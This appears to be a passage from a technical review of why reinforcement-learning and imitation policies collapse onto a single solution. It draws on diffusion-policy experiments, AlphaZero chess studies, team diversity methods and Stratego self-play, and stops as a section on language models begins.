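A Gaussian policy draws $a$ from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Its expected reward is

$$J(\mu,\sigma) = \frac{w}{s}\left(e^{-(\mu-1)^2/2s^2} + e^{-(\mu+1)^2/2s^2}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The randomness in the agent's moves blurs the two peaks, widening them from $w$ to $s$. Once $s$ reaches 1, which happens at $\sigma \approx 0.95$, they merge into a single peak at 0. So the best place to aim depends on how random the policy is:

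| Standard deviation | Expected reward, aiming at 0 | Expected reward, aiming at +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.363 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.236 | 0.516 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.949 |

A policy that starts with a wide curve therefore learns to aim between the goals. If its mean is exactly 0, the pulls to the left and right cancel, and the best standard deviation for that mean is 0.95, which earns 0.364. The gradient is then zero, even though the policy could earn far more by narrowing its curve and moving to one side. Random errors in training eventually push the mean off centre, and the policy settles on one goal. An entropy bonus can delay or prevent this because it rewards a wide curve.

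A diffusion policy can aim at both goals. During training, the program takes an example of a good action, mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$ and trains the network to recover the original. The noisy action is $x = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\bar\alpha$ means more noise. If half of the good actions are −1 and half are +1, the best estimate of the original is

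$$\mathbb{E}[a \mid x] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x}{1-\bar\alpha}\right).$$

When $x = 0.5$ and there is a lot of noise ($\bar\alpha = 0.1$), the estimate is 0.17, close to the average of the two goals. With little noise ($\bar\alpha = 0.9$), it is above 0.999. To choose an action, the policy starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Both goals remain possible during the early steps, and the later steps settle on one. About half of the random starting points lead to each goal.

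This policy earns no more than one that always goes right with equally small errors. Because keeping both goals does not increase expected return, winner-take-all learning could still remove one of them.

### Tests with four goals

In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) introduced soft Q-learning, an early alternative to the Gaussian policy. Its network turns random noise into an action. The objective includes an entropy bonus, and each update moves the sampled actions towards higher estimated value and away from one another. They compared it with DDPG, a standard algorithm whose policy outputs a single action.

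In the simplest test, a point could move to any of four goals placed symmetrically around it. The soft Q-learning policy reached all four on different attempts, while the DDPG policy committed to one at random.

Two harder tests had a better option that the agent couldn't recognise at first. A simulated swimming snake earned reward for its speed in either direction, plus a larger reward for crossing a finish line ahead of it. The snake ended up swimming forward in every soft Q-learning run, but settled on swimming backward in 20% of the DDPG runs. In a maze, a four-legged robot had to choose between two passages that looked alike, one of them blocked further on. It found the open passage in every soft Q-learning run, compared with 60% of the DDPG runs. The variety in soft Q-learning's behaviour was useful because it lasted long enough for the agent to find the better option. It could then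 fade, as it did when the snake eventually stopped swimming backward.

Haarnoja and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot with a reward for speed in any direction, so every direction earned the same reward at a given speed. The soft Q-learning policy ran in random directions, while the DDPG policy always ran in the same one. When they then put the robots in hallways, the soft Q-learning policy was a better starting point for further training.

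All of these comparisons changed both the objective and the architecture, so either the entropy bonus or the noise-driven network could explain the differences. The two may also depend on each other. Haarnoja and colleagues note that their network would learn only the single best action without the term that pushes actions apart.

The four-goal test became a standard demonstration. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* to introduce DIPO, the diffusion method tested in the ant maze. DIPO nudges each stored action in the direction that raises its estimated value, then trains a diffusion policy to imitate the nudged actions. Its policy headed for all four goals, while policies trained with SAC, TD3 and PPO did not.

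Liu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization*, put scores on the difference. Their agent pays a cost for its distance from the nearest goal and earns a bonus on arrival. They started it at points where two or more goals are equally near:

| Starting point | Gaussian policy | Diffusion policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | −41.80 | −11.94 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | −16.47 | 1.82 |
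| (−2.5, 2.5) | −6.47 | 1.49 |

The Gaussian policy barely moved on its first step because the pulls towards opposite goals averaged out. The same thing happens in the example on the line, where a wide bell curve is centred on the middle.

However, the scores measure hesitation rather than lack of variety. An agent that always chose the same goal from among the nearest ones would have scored about as well as the diffusion agent, and DDPG's policy in the 2017 test did commit to one goal. The Gaussian scores also differ by 10 points between two mirror-image starting positions, which suggests that chance in training had a large effect.

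The comparison doesn't isolate the architecture either, because the diffusion agent's objective includes an entropy bonus and a second term that pulls the policy towards a standard bell curve. Ordinary PPO has nothing like the second term. When Liu and colleagues removed that term on other tasks, training became less stable and sometimes failed.

### Diffusion agents that still learn one route

The four-goal test is easy to explore because the reward guides the agent towards a goal from anywhere. *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient* tests diffusion policies on eight harder tasks that reward the agent only when it succeeds. Four are ant mazes, including the one with a single block in the middle, and four use a simulated robot arm. The table compares DDiffPG with DIPO, the closest of the other diffusion methods. Modes are the number of distinct solutions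 found over 20 attempts, and steps are the average length of an attempt.

| Task | Solutions available | Modes, DDiffPG | Modes, DIPO | Steps, DDiffPG | Steps, DIPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze 1 | 2 routes to one goal | 2 | 1 | 75.7 | 75.3 |
| Maze 2 | 2 goals, one worth more | 2 | 1 | 66.8 | 34.6 |
| Maze 3 | 5 routes to two goals | 4.3 | 1 | 142.5 | 99.3 |
| Maze 4 | 4 routes to two goals | 3.8 | 1 | 151.1 | 86.9 |
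| Reach past an obstacle | 4 ways round | 2.8 | 1 | 23.8 | 18.6 |
| Insert a peg | 2 holes | 2 | 1 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Close a drawer | 4 drawers | 3.5 | 1 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| Open a cabinet | 2 levels | 2 | 1 | 21.1 | 19.6 |

TD3 and SAC also learned one mode on every task, as did Diffusion-QL, another diffusion method. (The experiments used five training seeds, but the captions describe averages over 20 seeds, so it's unclear how many trained agents each count covers.)

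These results help separate the effects of the two changes in soft Q-learning, the entropy bonus and the more expressive policy. SAC has an entropy bonus but a Gaussian policy, while DIPO has a diffusion policy but no entropy bonus. Neither kept a second mode on any of the eight tasks, so neither change was enough by itself when rewards were sparse.

Discounting helps to explain why the ant settles on the first route it completes. Suppose it reaches the goal by the left route in 75 steps. The discount factor in these experiments is 0.99, so as the ant learns from that success, the estimated value of going left at the start rises towards 0.99^75 = 0.47. The right route is equally short, but the ant has never completed it, so the estimated value of going right stays near zero and training favours the left.

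Even if the ant succeeds once on the right by luck, it may not choose that route again. An unpractised ant might need 120 steps on the right route, which would give the route a value of only 0.99^120 = 0.30. The right route looks worse than the left until the ant has practised it, so an agent that follows its value estimates is unlikely to practise it.

DDiffPG avoids the comparison by treating each route separately:

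1. The program groups successful attempts by the similarity of their paths and adds each failed attempt to the group it most resembles.
2. Each group trains its own value function, using only that group's attempts. One more value function learns from the novelty bonus alone, so the agent keeps exploring after it has mastered a route.
3. The program nudges each stored action towards higher value, according to its own group's value function.
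4. The diffusion policy learns to imitate the nudged actions, in batches that contain examples from every group.

The left route can't crowd out the right one here, because the right route has its own value function and its own share of each batch. The paper tests settings such as the batch size and the number of diffusion steps, but it doesn't remove the separate value functions or the mixed batches one at a time. It also doesn't test a Gaussian policy with both of them. So the results show that a diffusion policy isn't sufficient for variety, but they don't show which other parts of DDiffPG are needed, or whether the method needs a diffusion policy at all.

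The extra routes have a price. In maze 4, DDiffPG took 151 steps on average and DIPO took 87. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward after 151 steps is worth about 0.22, and one after 87 steps about 0.42. Both agents always reached the goal, so DIPO was clearly better by the standard of expected return. DDiffPG keeps longer routes deliberately, which means that part of the difference in variety comes from what each method is trying to achieve. (Maze 2 is different. There, DIPO's single mode was the nearer goal with the smaller reward, and it succeeded only 75% of the time.)

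The extra routes still helped in the test with random obstacles, where DDiffPG's planner could switch between them. Diffusion-QL and DIPO did no better than TD3 and SAC in that test. A diffusion network did not protect an agent from a blocked route if training had left the agent with only that route.

### Starting with several modes

An agent that learns from scratch may never find the second route. An experimenter can rule that out by starting with a policy that can already produce several solutions and then training it for reward.

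In *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, Simsir and Oguz (2026) froze the network of a diffusion policy that could reach four equally rewarded goals. A diffusion policy's action depends on its starting noise, so a second, smaller policy can steer it by choosing that noise. DSRL, an existing method, trains the second policy to choose the noise that leads to the most reward. In this test, DSRL narrowed the behaviour to a small subset of the goals.

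The frozen network could still have reached all four goals if given ordinary noise, so the collapse happened without any loss of ability in that network. However, the steering policy has its own architecture, which may have been too limited to keep all four goals.

Simsir and Oguz's own method keeps the random noise $\varepsilon$ and adds a learned shift $\Delta$ to it. Training limits the average squared size of the shift, which is roughly twice the KL divergence from the original noise distribution. The method preserved more of the original variety than DSRL did. Much like the KL penalty on language models, the limit keeps the trained policy close to one that was already varied.

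Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, also steer a frozen diffusion policy through its noise. They add a bonus for behaviour that a second network can recognise, as SMERL does. They introduce the task reward only after the steering policy has learned to produce distinct behaviours, because a strong task reward could cause collapse before the policy has found them. On robot tasks, this method matched or improved on the success of ordinary fine-tuning and preserved more modes.

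### Collapse without a reward

In all the experiments so far, reward played some part in the final training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, instead trained diffusion policies purely to imitate demonstrations, so there was no return to maximise and no value function that could favour one route.

Their main task, Push-T, is to push a T-shaped block into a target position. They started the block rotated 180 degrees from its target, so that turning it clockwise and counterclockwise are equally good. The original demonstrations split 43 to 57 between the two directions. They removed this imbalance by pairing each demonstration in every training batch with its mirror image, so the policy trained on equal numbers of both directions.

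Ten policies, trained with different seeds, each made 50 attempts from the same starting position. All ten collapsed toward a single direction. On average, 97.6% of a policy's attempts went in its preferred direction, and eight policies never used the other direction at all. The preferred direction varied from seed to seed, so the geometry of the task can't explain the collapse.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether diffusion itself was the cause. For the starting position, they calculated the ideal denoiser directly from the demonstrations, much as the tanh formula does for two goals. This denoiser produced both directions about equally often with the same number of denoising steps as the trained policies. From 256 random starting points, it generated actions resembling 174 different demonstrations, while the trained networks covered an average of 2.6 from the same points.

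So the trained networks had not learned the best solution to their training problem. Zhang and colleagues propose an explanation that starts with how ordinary training pairs each action with noise at random. Because of this, clockwise and counterclockwise pushes can produce very similar noisy inputs. The best estimate for such an input is an average of the two pushes, and the network has to learn how that average splits toward one push or the other as the noise decreases. If it learns too weak a split, a small accidental bias can send nearly every starting point in the same direction.

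They tested this by moving a noisy input from one direction's typical action towards the other's and measuring how much the network's estimate changed. The ideal denoiser's estimate changed by 4.29, while the trained network's changed by only 0.24.

The remedy changes only how actions are paired with noise samples. In each batch, the program chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance between actions and noise. In the two-goal example, this would pair the +1 actions with the higher noise values and the −1 actions with the lower ones. A noisy action of 0.5 would then always come from +1, so the best estimate at $\bar\alpha = 0.1$ would be 1 instead of 0.17, and the network would no longer have to learn a gradual split.

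The network, the demonstrations, the form of the loss and the way the policy generates actions all stayed the same. The table shows how often each policy chose its preferred option on the tasks with two options:

| Task | Seeds | Preferred option, random pairing | Preferred option, matched pairing | Performance, random → matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 10 | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% → 95.4% |
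| Stack blocks | 3 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% → 96.7% |
| Put bread in a basket | 3 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% → 97.8% |
| Put a banana on a plate (real robot) | 1 | 100% | 50% | 75% → 60% |
| Put a can in a bin (real robot) | 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% → 90% |

(Performance is the share of the target that the block covers in Push-T and the success rate elsewhere.)

The 65% for Push-T is closer to an even split than it looks, because each policy's preferred direction is whichever one it used more often. A policy equally likely to choose either direction would average about 56% over 50 attempts. Still, matched pairing left some imbalance, especially in block stacking.

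On two tasks, the ordinary policies never used one of the four options, and matched pairing restored it. But when the robot had to rotate an object to show its QR code, the restored option succeeded only 40% of the time, and the overall success rate fell from 86.7% to 73.3%.

The results also depended on when matching began. The Push-T policies in the table used ordinary pairing for the first 50 passes through the data, and the preferred direction's share was 65%. When Zhang and colleagues waited until pass 100 to start matching, the share was 77%. Matching from the beginning gave about the same balance as starting after pass 50, but the policies covered less of the target. The collapse therefore develops gradually during training, and a later correction undoes less of it.

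These policies collapsed without any reward, so reward maximisation isn't necessary for mode collapse. The architecture alone doesn't explain the collapse either, because the same network kept both directions once the pairing changed. For Push-T, the learning process is the best explanation. A different network might still have learned the split more easily, so architecture could affect how likely collapse is.

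This makes results from reinforcement learning with diffusion policies harder to interpret. DIPO trains its policy by imitating improved actions, and it also pairs actions with noise at random. Some of its collapse in the ant mazes could therefore come from the imitation step rather than the value estimates. DDiffPG also uses random pairing but still kept several routes, possibly because its network often receives information about which route an example belongs to, which removes much of the ambiguity.

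### Do diffusion policies do better because they keep several modes?

Diffusion policies often outperform simpler ones, but a higher score doesn't show that an agent has kept more modes. Researchers have often credited the higher scores to these policies' ability to represent several actions. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that their diffusion agent scored higher than Gaussian PPO on seven of eight simulated-robot benchmarks, but they didn't count modes on those tasks.

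*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) used 28 imitation-learning benchmarks to compare flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies, with regression policies, which output one action for each observation. Earlier comparisons had often used different networks for the two kinds of policy. When Pan and colleagues used the same networks for both, most of the flow policies' advantage disappeared. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that require high precision.

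They then looked for several modes directly by sampling many actions from the flow policy at ambiguous moments, such as a Push-T position where going left and going right are equivalent. The samples formed a single cluster, and in Push-T they all went to the same side, as Zhang and colleagues later found with diffusion policies.

As a second check, Pan and colleagues replaced the flow policy's random action with the average of 64 samples. If a policy splits evenly between −1 and +1, the average of its actions is 0, which misses both goals. But success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task.

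A third check gave a less clear result. On the original human demonstrations, flow policies succeeded 78% of the time and regression policies 58%. Pan and colleagues then collected new demonstrations from a policy with no randomness, which left no variety to represent, and the success rates became 72% and 64%. They emphasise that a gap remained, but it shrank from 20 points to 8, so variety in the human demonstrations may account for more of the original advantage than they suggest. The gap may also have shrunk because the new demonstrations were easier for a regression policy to copy.

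Their strongest evidence comes from MIP, a simpler policy that predicts an action, then feeds a scaled-down version of that prediction back into the same network and predicts again. Training adds noise to the second step, but the finished policy has no randomness, so it can't represent two actions for one observation. It nevertheless performed about as well as the flow policies. On the hardest of four task groups in the LIBERO benchmark, for instance, it succeeded 82.2% of the time and the flow policy 81.6%. Versions with only the training noise or only the second step did worse, which suggests that the advantage comes from combining the two.

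Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to the data. Robot observations contain so many numbers that two demonstrations rarely show different actions for nearly the same observation, and a policy can fit them all by changing its action sharply as the observation changes. That can't fully explain the missing modes in Push-T, because Zhang and colleagues' demonstrations included both directions for the same starting position, and their policies still collapsed.

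Quick switching does explain how a policy without randomness can look varied. In a simulated kitchen where the robot can do several chores in any order, Pan and colleagues recorded 1,000 attempts with each method. The regression policy and MIP completed the chores in about as wide a range of orders as the flow policy. In the terms used for the ant, regression and MIP repeat themselves from any given state but aren't rigid, because small differences between attempts lead them to different orders.

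## Chess engines trained by self-play

A chess policy network gives every legal move a separate probability, so it can represent any mixture of moves in a position. This avoids the problem of a bell curve centred between two goals. If the policy still settles on one of several good moves, the form of its output is not the reason.

The best-studied example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2018 that learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

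### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe the procedure in detail. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, called the prior, and an estimate of the game's result. A tree search then runs hundreds of simulations, each with three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until reaching a position that the search hasn't evaluated yet.
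2. Run the network on that position to get its prior and estimated result.
3. Go back along the path, adding 1 to each move's visit count and updating its average value.

The most promising move is the one with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + C\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $P(a)$ its prior, $N(a)$ its visit count, $N$ the total number of visits and $C$ a number that sets how widely to explore.

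For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaZero picks each move at random, favouring those its search visited more often. After that, and throughout evaluation games and puzzles, it plays the most visited move. Training adjusts the network to predict the results of the training games and to match the search's distribution over moves, so the next search starts from a better prior.

The formula implies that the search visits two moves with equal average values in proportion to their priors, because it keeps the second terms level. A 60:40 prior leads to about 60:40 visits, and a network that copies those visits stays at 60:40. The training loop therefore preserves the ratio between tied moves, as the natural gradient does. But an engine that always plays the most visited move will play the 60% move every time.

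Repeated rounds of search and training turn a near-tie between two moves into a strong preference for one. Suppose two moves have equal priors, and one is better by 0.02, or one percentage point of expected score. With 800 simulations and $C = 1.25$, the search splits its visits about 61:39. If the network copies that split and the search runs again, the split becomes 70:30, and after five rounds it is 89:11. An error of 0.02 in the estimated values would have the same effect as a real difference, so the network can come to prefer one of two equally good moves.

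AlphaZero has two features that work against this narrowing. It chooses early moves randomly, and during training it mixes random noise into its priors. Neither applies when it plays greedily in evaluation.

### First moves, in the network and in human games

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) measured how evenly the network's prior spreads over White's 20 possible first moves. It compared AlphaZero networks trained from three seeds with recorded human games. The last column converts the paper's entropies into effective numbers of moves.

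| Source | Entropy in bits | Effective number of first moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even spread over all moves, as at the start of training | 4.32 | 20 |
| Trained network, seed 1 | 2.76 | 6.8 |
| Trained network, seed 2 | 2.81 | 7.0 |
| Trained network, seed 3 | 3.02 | 8.1 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero considered a narrower range of first moves as it trained, while the range humans played widened over the centuries. If the figures are taken at face value, the trained networks still considered about twice as many first moves as modern experts played.

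The two kinds of figure measure different things, though. The network's figure describes one policy before search, and the noise and random moves in its training games help keep that policy broad. With search and greedy move selection, the same network would open almost every game with the same move. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, call AlphaZero approximately deterministic under identical search settings, and they had to sample its early moves to get varied games.

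The human figure pools moves played by many people, so it could be high even if each player always opened the same way. Individual experts do seem to vary their openings. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) found that most of a typical grandmaster's five most frequent openings belong to different families, but the pooled figure doesn't show how much of the variety comes from individuals. The earliest period also has only 135 recorded games.

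Much of the network's narrowing came from learning to avoid bad moves. Its opening preferences stayed roughly even for the first 25,000 training steps, while it learned what the pieces are worth. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the total prior probability it gave to four standard replies to 1. e4 (White advancing the king's pawn two squares) rose from about 20% to 80%. The reward explains this rise well, because weak replies lose more games.

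The reward does less to explain the choice among good moves. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies, the Berlin Defence (knight to f6) and a pawn move to a6. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between them. The table shows the prior for each reply in four training runs:

| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin Defence | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
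| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Two of the four runs strongly preferred one reply, and the other two strongly preferred another. All four had the same rules, reward and network design, so the split most likely came from chance during learning. Similarly, the ants kept whichever route they found first.

*Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) uses Stockfish, another chess engine, to argue that luck alone can reorder openings that perform about equally when each has only a few hundred games. For example, if 60% of games are draws and the two sides win equally often, the difference between two openings' average scores after 300 games each has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which would easily hide a real difference of one point. AlphaZero learns from far more games, but its estimates also change as its play improves.

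### Changing the rules of chess

Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero on ordinary chess and nine variants, using the same training settings each time. In one variant, neither side can castle, a special move that brings the king to safety. They measured the entropy of the network's prior over sequences of 20 half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). Dividing that entropy by 20 and converting it gives a typical number of options at each half-move:

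| Starting point | Ordinary chess | No castling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal starting position | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| After 1. e4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| After 1. Nf3, a knight move | 4.4 | 4.1 |

Removing castling slightly narrowed opening play overall but widened it after 1. e4. There, a small increase per half-move compounds over 20 half-moves, making the effective number of sequences about 40 times as large. The Berlin Defence again explains the difference. In ordinary chess, the trained network strongly preferred it as the answer to 1. e4 and often followed one long line that leads to drawish positions. White castles early in that line, so it cannot be played when castling is illegal.

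The learner and the reward for winning were the same under both sets of rules, so the rules affected how broadly the engine played. They determine how many moves are nearly as good as the best one. The number of legal moves doesn't explain the difference, because the network had the most options, about seven per half-move, in a variant that limits pawns to one square at a time and so has fewer legal moves. Games in that variant were also among the most likely to end in a draw, which fits the idea that slower play leaves more moves close to equal.

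The castling result may depend on the random seed. Half of McGrath and colleagues' runs preferred the other reply to the Ruy Lopez, so a different seed in ordinary chess might have produced a wider or narrower tree after 1. e4. Tomašev and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between seeds, and the overall difference, 4.2 options compared with 4.0, is small enough to be chance.

### Training a team to play differently

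Zahavy and colleagues tried to get several styles of play from one network. Their system, AZ_db, is a team of ten players that share weights. An extra input specifies the player, so the same position can lead to ten different priors and evaluations. The network also has an output that estimates future diversity rewards.

Player 0 receives the ordinary reward for winning. Each of the others receives a weighted sum of that reward and a diversity reward. To calculate the second part, the program records where each player's pieces tend to stand and whether it can still castle, averaged over its games. It calls this average $\psi_i$ for player $i$ and finds the teammate $j$ with the most similar average. If $\phi$ describes the position after a move, the diversity reward is

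$$r_d = \left(1-\left(\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\phi\cdot(\psi_i-\psi_j).$$

The last part is larger in positions that player $i$ reaches more often than its nearest teammate does. If player 5 often has a bishop on g2 and its nearest teammate rarely does, putting a bishop there adds to player 5's reward. The bracket controls how strongly the reward pushes the players apart. It is 7/8 at half the target distance $\ell_0$, zero at the target distance, and negative beyond it, where the reward pulls the players back together. Once the players are different enough, training can focus on winning.

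The players did develop different habits. Player 5 often placed its bishop on g2, and player 3 castled later than the others and occasionally on the opposite side. Zahavy and colleagues then counted how many different moves the team chose in each of 3,233 opening positions:

| Simulations per move | Average number of different moves |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 2.45 |
| 100,000 | 1.65 |

Each player still chooses greedily and repeats itself, so the variety is only across the group. The ten players chose fewer than three different moves on average, out of a possible ten. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that diversity may peak at 400 simulations because very weak and very strong players have less room for different styles, or because the diversity suits the conditions of training, which also used 400 simulations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also lacks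 a baseline count from ten ordinary AlphaZero runs, which might have differed from one another too, as McGrath and colleagues' runs did.

### Puzzles and matches

Zahavy and colleagues tested the team on five sets of puzzles, allowing 100 million simulations per position. A selection rule narrowed the team to the players whose own value estimates were close to the highest, then used the answer from the player with the lowest estimate in that group, to guard against overconfidence. In the last column, a puzzle counts as solved if any of the ten players solved it.

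| Puzzle set | Puzzles | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team with selection rule | Any player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 97.0% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Challenge | 15 | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Penrose | 53 | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Lichess | 560 | 93.7% | 96.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The team's clearest gain over player 0 was on Hard Talkchess, where the selection rule added nine percentage points. The figures in the last column are an upper limit, because they assume the right player is chosen, which requires knowing the solution.

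As with SMERL's five behaviours, the extra attempts alone could explain some of the gain. Zahavy and colleagues tested this on the Lichess puzzles by letting the best player search repeatedly with different random seeds. The mixed team solved more puzzles than the best player's repeated searches at every team size they tried. This is good evidence that the differences between players helped.

Player 0's own advantage over ordinary AlphaZero is less certain. In a smaller version of the experiment, with five players, less training and one million simulations, Player 0 solved 15.6% of the Challenge set, while ordinary AlphaZero solved 28.9%. That set has only 15 puzzles, so different results on a few of them can reverse which system scores higher.

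In matches against AlphaZero, the players started from 74 openings that a grandmaster had chosen to favour one side, which makes draws less common. They played each opening as both White and Black, with 400 simulations per move. Player 0 scored 54.25%, an advantage of 29.6 points on the Elo scale of playing strength. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the score to 57.18%, or 50.3 Elo.

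Player 0 alone achieved more than half of the 50-point gain, and all ten players beat AlphaZero, by 21 to 30 Elo. The rest of the gain depends on knowing which player is good at which opening. For each game, the program chose a player using the results of other games with the same opening and opponent, so the test doesn't show that it could choose as well in an unfamiliar opening.

### What made the team stronger?

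Separate training runs can also produce useful variety. Zahavy and colleagues trained ordinary AlphaZero with three random seeds and treated the three networks as a team. The team solved more puzzles than the first network alone, even though all three had the same reward. Combining three AZ_db runs worked better still, which suggests that the diversity methods add to the variety that comes from chance. But each AZ_db run contained five players, so the comparison was between up to 15 players and three. On the other hand, training an AZ_db run takes about as much compute as one ordinary run, a third of what three seeds require.

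Player 0 and AlphaZero were both trained only to win, so their rewards can't explain why player 0 beat AlphaZero. Player 0 shared its network with players that reached different positions, and the network also learned from their games. The network's input also included the player's identity. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the more varied training data helped. That is plausible, but the large version had only one training run, so the 30-point advantage may be partly due to a lucky random seed.

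The other nine players differed in even more ways. They had a different reward, a network that could represent separate players, and different training games, and their search also used the diversity reward when choosing moves. A cleaner test of the diversity reward would be to train the same ten-player network without it and change nothing else. The paper's appendix reports some teams trained without it, but uses them mainly to compare ways of pairing opponents, none of which proved clearly better.

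### Practising from puzzle positions

Another experiment by Zahavy and colleagues gives stronger evidence about training experience. The Penrose set includes blocked positions in which one side has many more pieces but can't make progress, so the game is a draw. Engines tend to mistake these positions for wins. To solve a position, an engine must search it and reach a value estimate close to the correct result.

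Zahavy and colleagues started half of AlphaZero's training games from puzzle positions and the rest from the normal starting position. They didn't provide the solutions. Each later row in the table adds one more change:

| Training games | Challenge set | Penrose set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary self-play | 11.76% | 3.64% |
| Half start from puzzles | 76.47% | 96.23% |
| Also start from later steps of the puzzles | 88.23% | 96.23% |
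| Also choose early moves more randomly | 94.11% | 96.23% |
| Also vary the counter for the 50-move draw rule | 94.11% | 100% |

The 3.64% is doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper reports 40.88% for ordinary AlphaZero on the Penrose set with the same version and number of simulations. The paper uses two tolerances for a correct value, and the lower figure may come from the stricter one. The lower figure may also come from an earlier set, since 3.64% equals 2 out of 55 and the published set has 53 positions. An increase to 96.23% is large even from 40.88%.

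The second row used the same reward and network, so neither had prevented AlphaZero from learning these positions. Ordinary self-play had rarely, if ever, produced similar positions. In the terms used for the ant, AlphaZero was rigid because its own style of play determined which positions it trained on.

AlphaZero's new knowledge didn't transfer well to positions unlike those it had trained on. When the experimenters held back 17 positions chosen at random, many of them variations of positions in the training set, AlphaZero solved 88.24% of them. When they instead held back one of Penrose's original positions and all its variations, it solved 11.76%.

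Starting training games from other positions can also improve play in general. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes Go-Exploit, which starts some training games from positions stored earlier in training. Go-Exploit learned from fewer games and played better than ordinary AlphaZero at Connect Four and at Go on a small board. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) explains, citing earlier work, that when every game begins at the initial position, the engine may get too little training on important positions deeper in the game.

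The moves shown for each position in the training data also affect how varied a model's play is. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to imitate perfect play in tic-tac-toe and three variants. One training set gave a single optimal move for each position and another gave all of them, using the same positions and the same number of examples. When the model wrote out its reasoning before moving, training on single moves made it almost deterministic, even where several moves were equally good. Training on all the optimal moves gave similar accuracy on the positions used in training and kept much more variety.

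That training involved no reward, so the narrowness came from the examples. AlphaZero's network learns from the search's whole distribution over moves, not only from the move played. This may help explain why its prior stays fairly broad.

### Games with no single best strategy

The board game Stratego, unlike chess, calls for randomised play, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces before the first move and a predictable arrangement would help the opponent.

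Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that also learns by self-play. Two networks learn from the results of the games, one to arrange the pieces and the other to move them. In a match, the program draws each arrangement at random from the first network's distribution. Training includes a regularisation term that starts strong and weakens over time, and the updates shrink with it. According to Sokota and colleagues, this prevents the policy from cycling through strategies that each beat the one before.

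Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. A program with predictable starting arrangements would probably have done much worse, although the match didn't measure how varied Ataraxos's arrangements were. Self-play for wins can therefore produce a policy that randomises effectively when the game rewards randomising, at least with suitable regularisation.

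Training against too few opponents can still cause narrow play in such games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to write programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors, suggests this may explain some of its weaker results. A new program trained mostly against one recent opponent may learn to beat that opponent but remain easy for others to exploit.

The policy architecture matters more when actions are continuous, such as the size of a poker bet. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) replaces the usual single bell curve with several, and the policy learns a probability for each. It also adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy near an earlier version of itself.

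They tested the penalty separately on three games in which a single action is optimal, so the policy didn't need the extra bell curves. Ordinary gradient training failed to settle on that action until they added the penalty. With neural networks and sampled games, the penalty made the policies at least ten times less exploitable. In one game, the best strategy mixes more actions than the policy's bell curves could represent, and a method that keeps adding new policies to its mixture came closer to the optimum.

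## Language models trained on problems with several correct answers

AlphaZero starts from random play, but a language model can often solve a problem in several ways before reinforcement learning begins. Experimenters can therefore count how many different solutions it finds before and after training.

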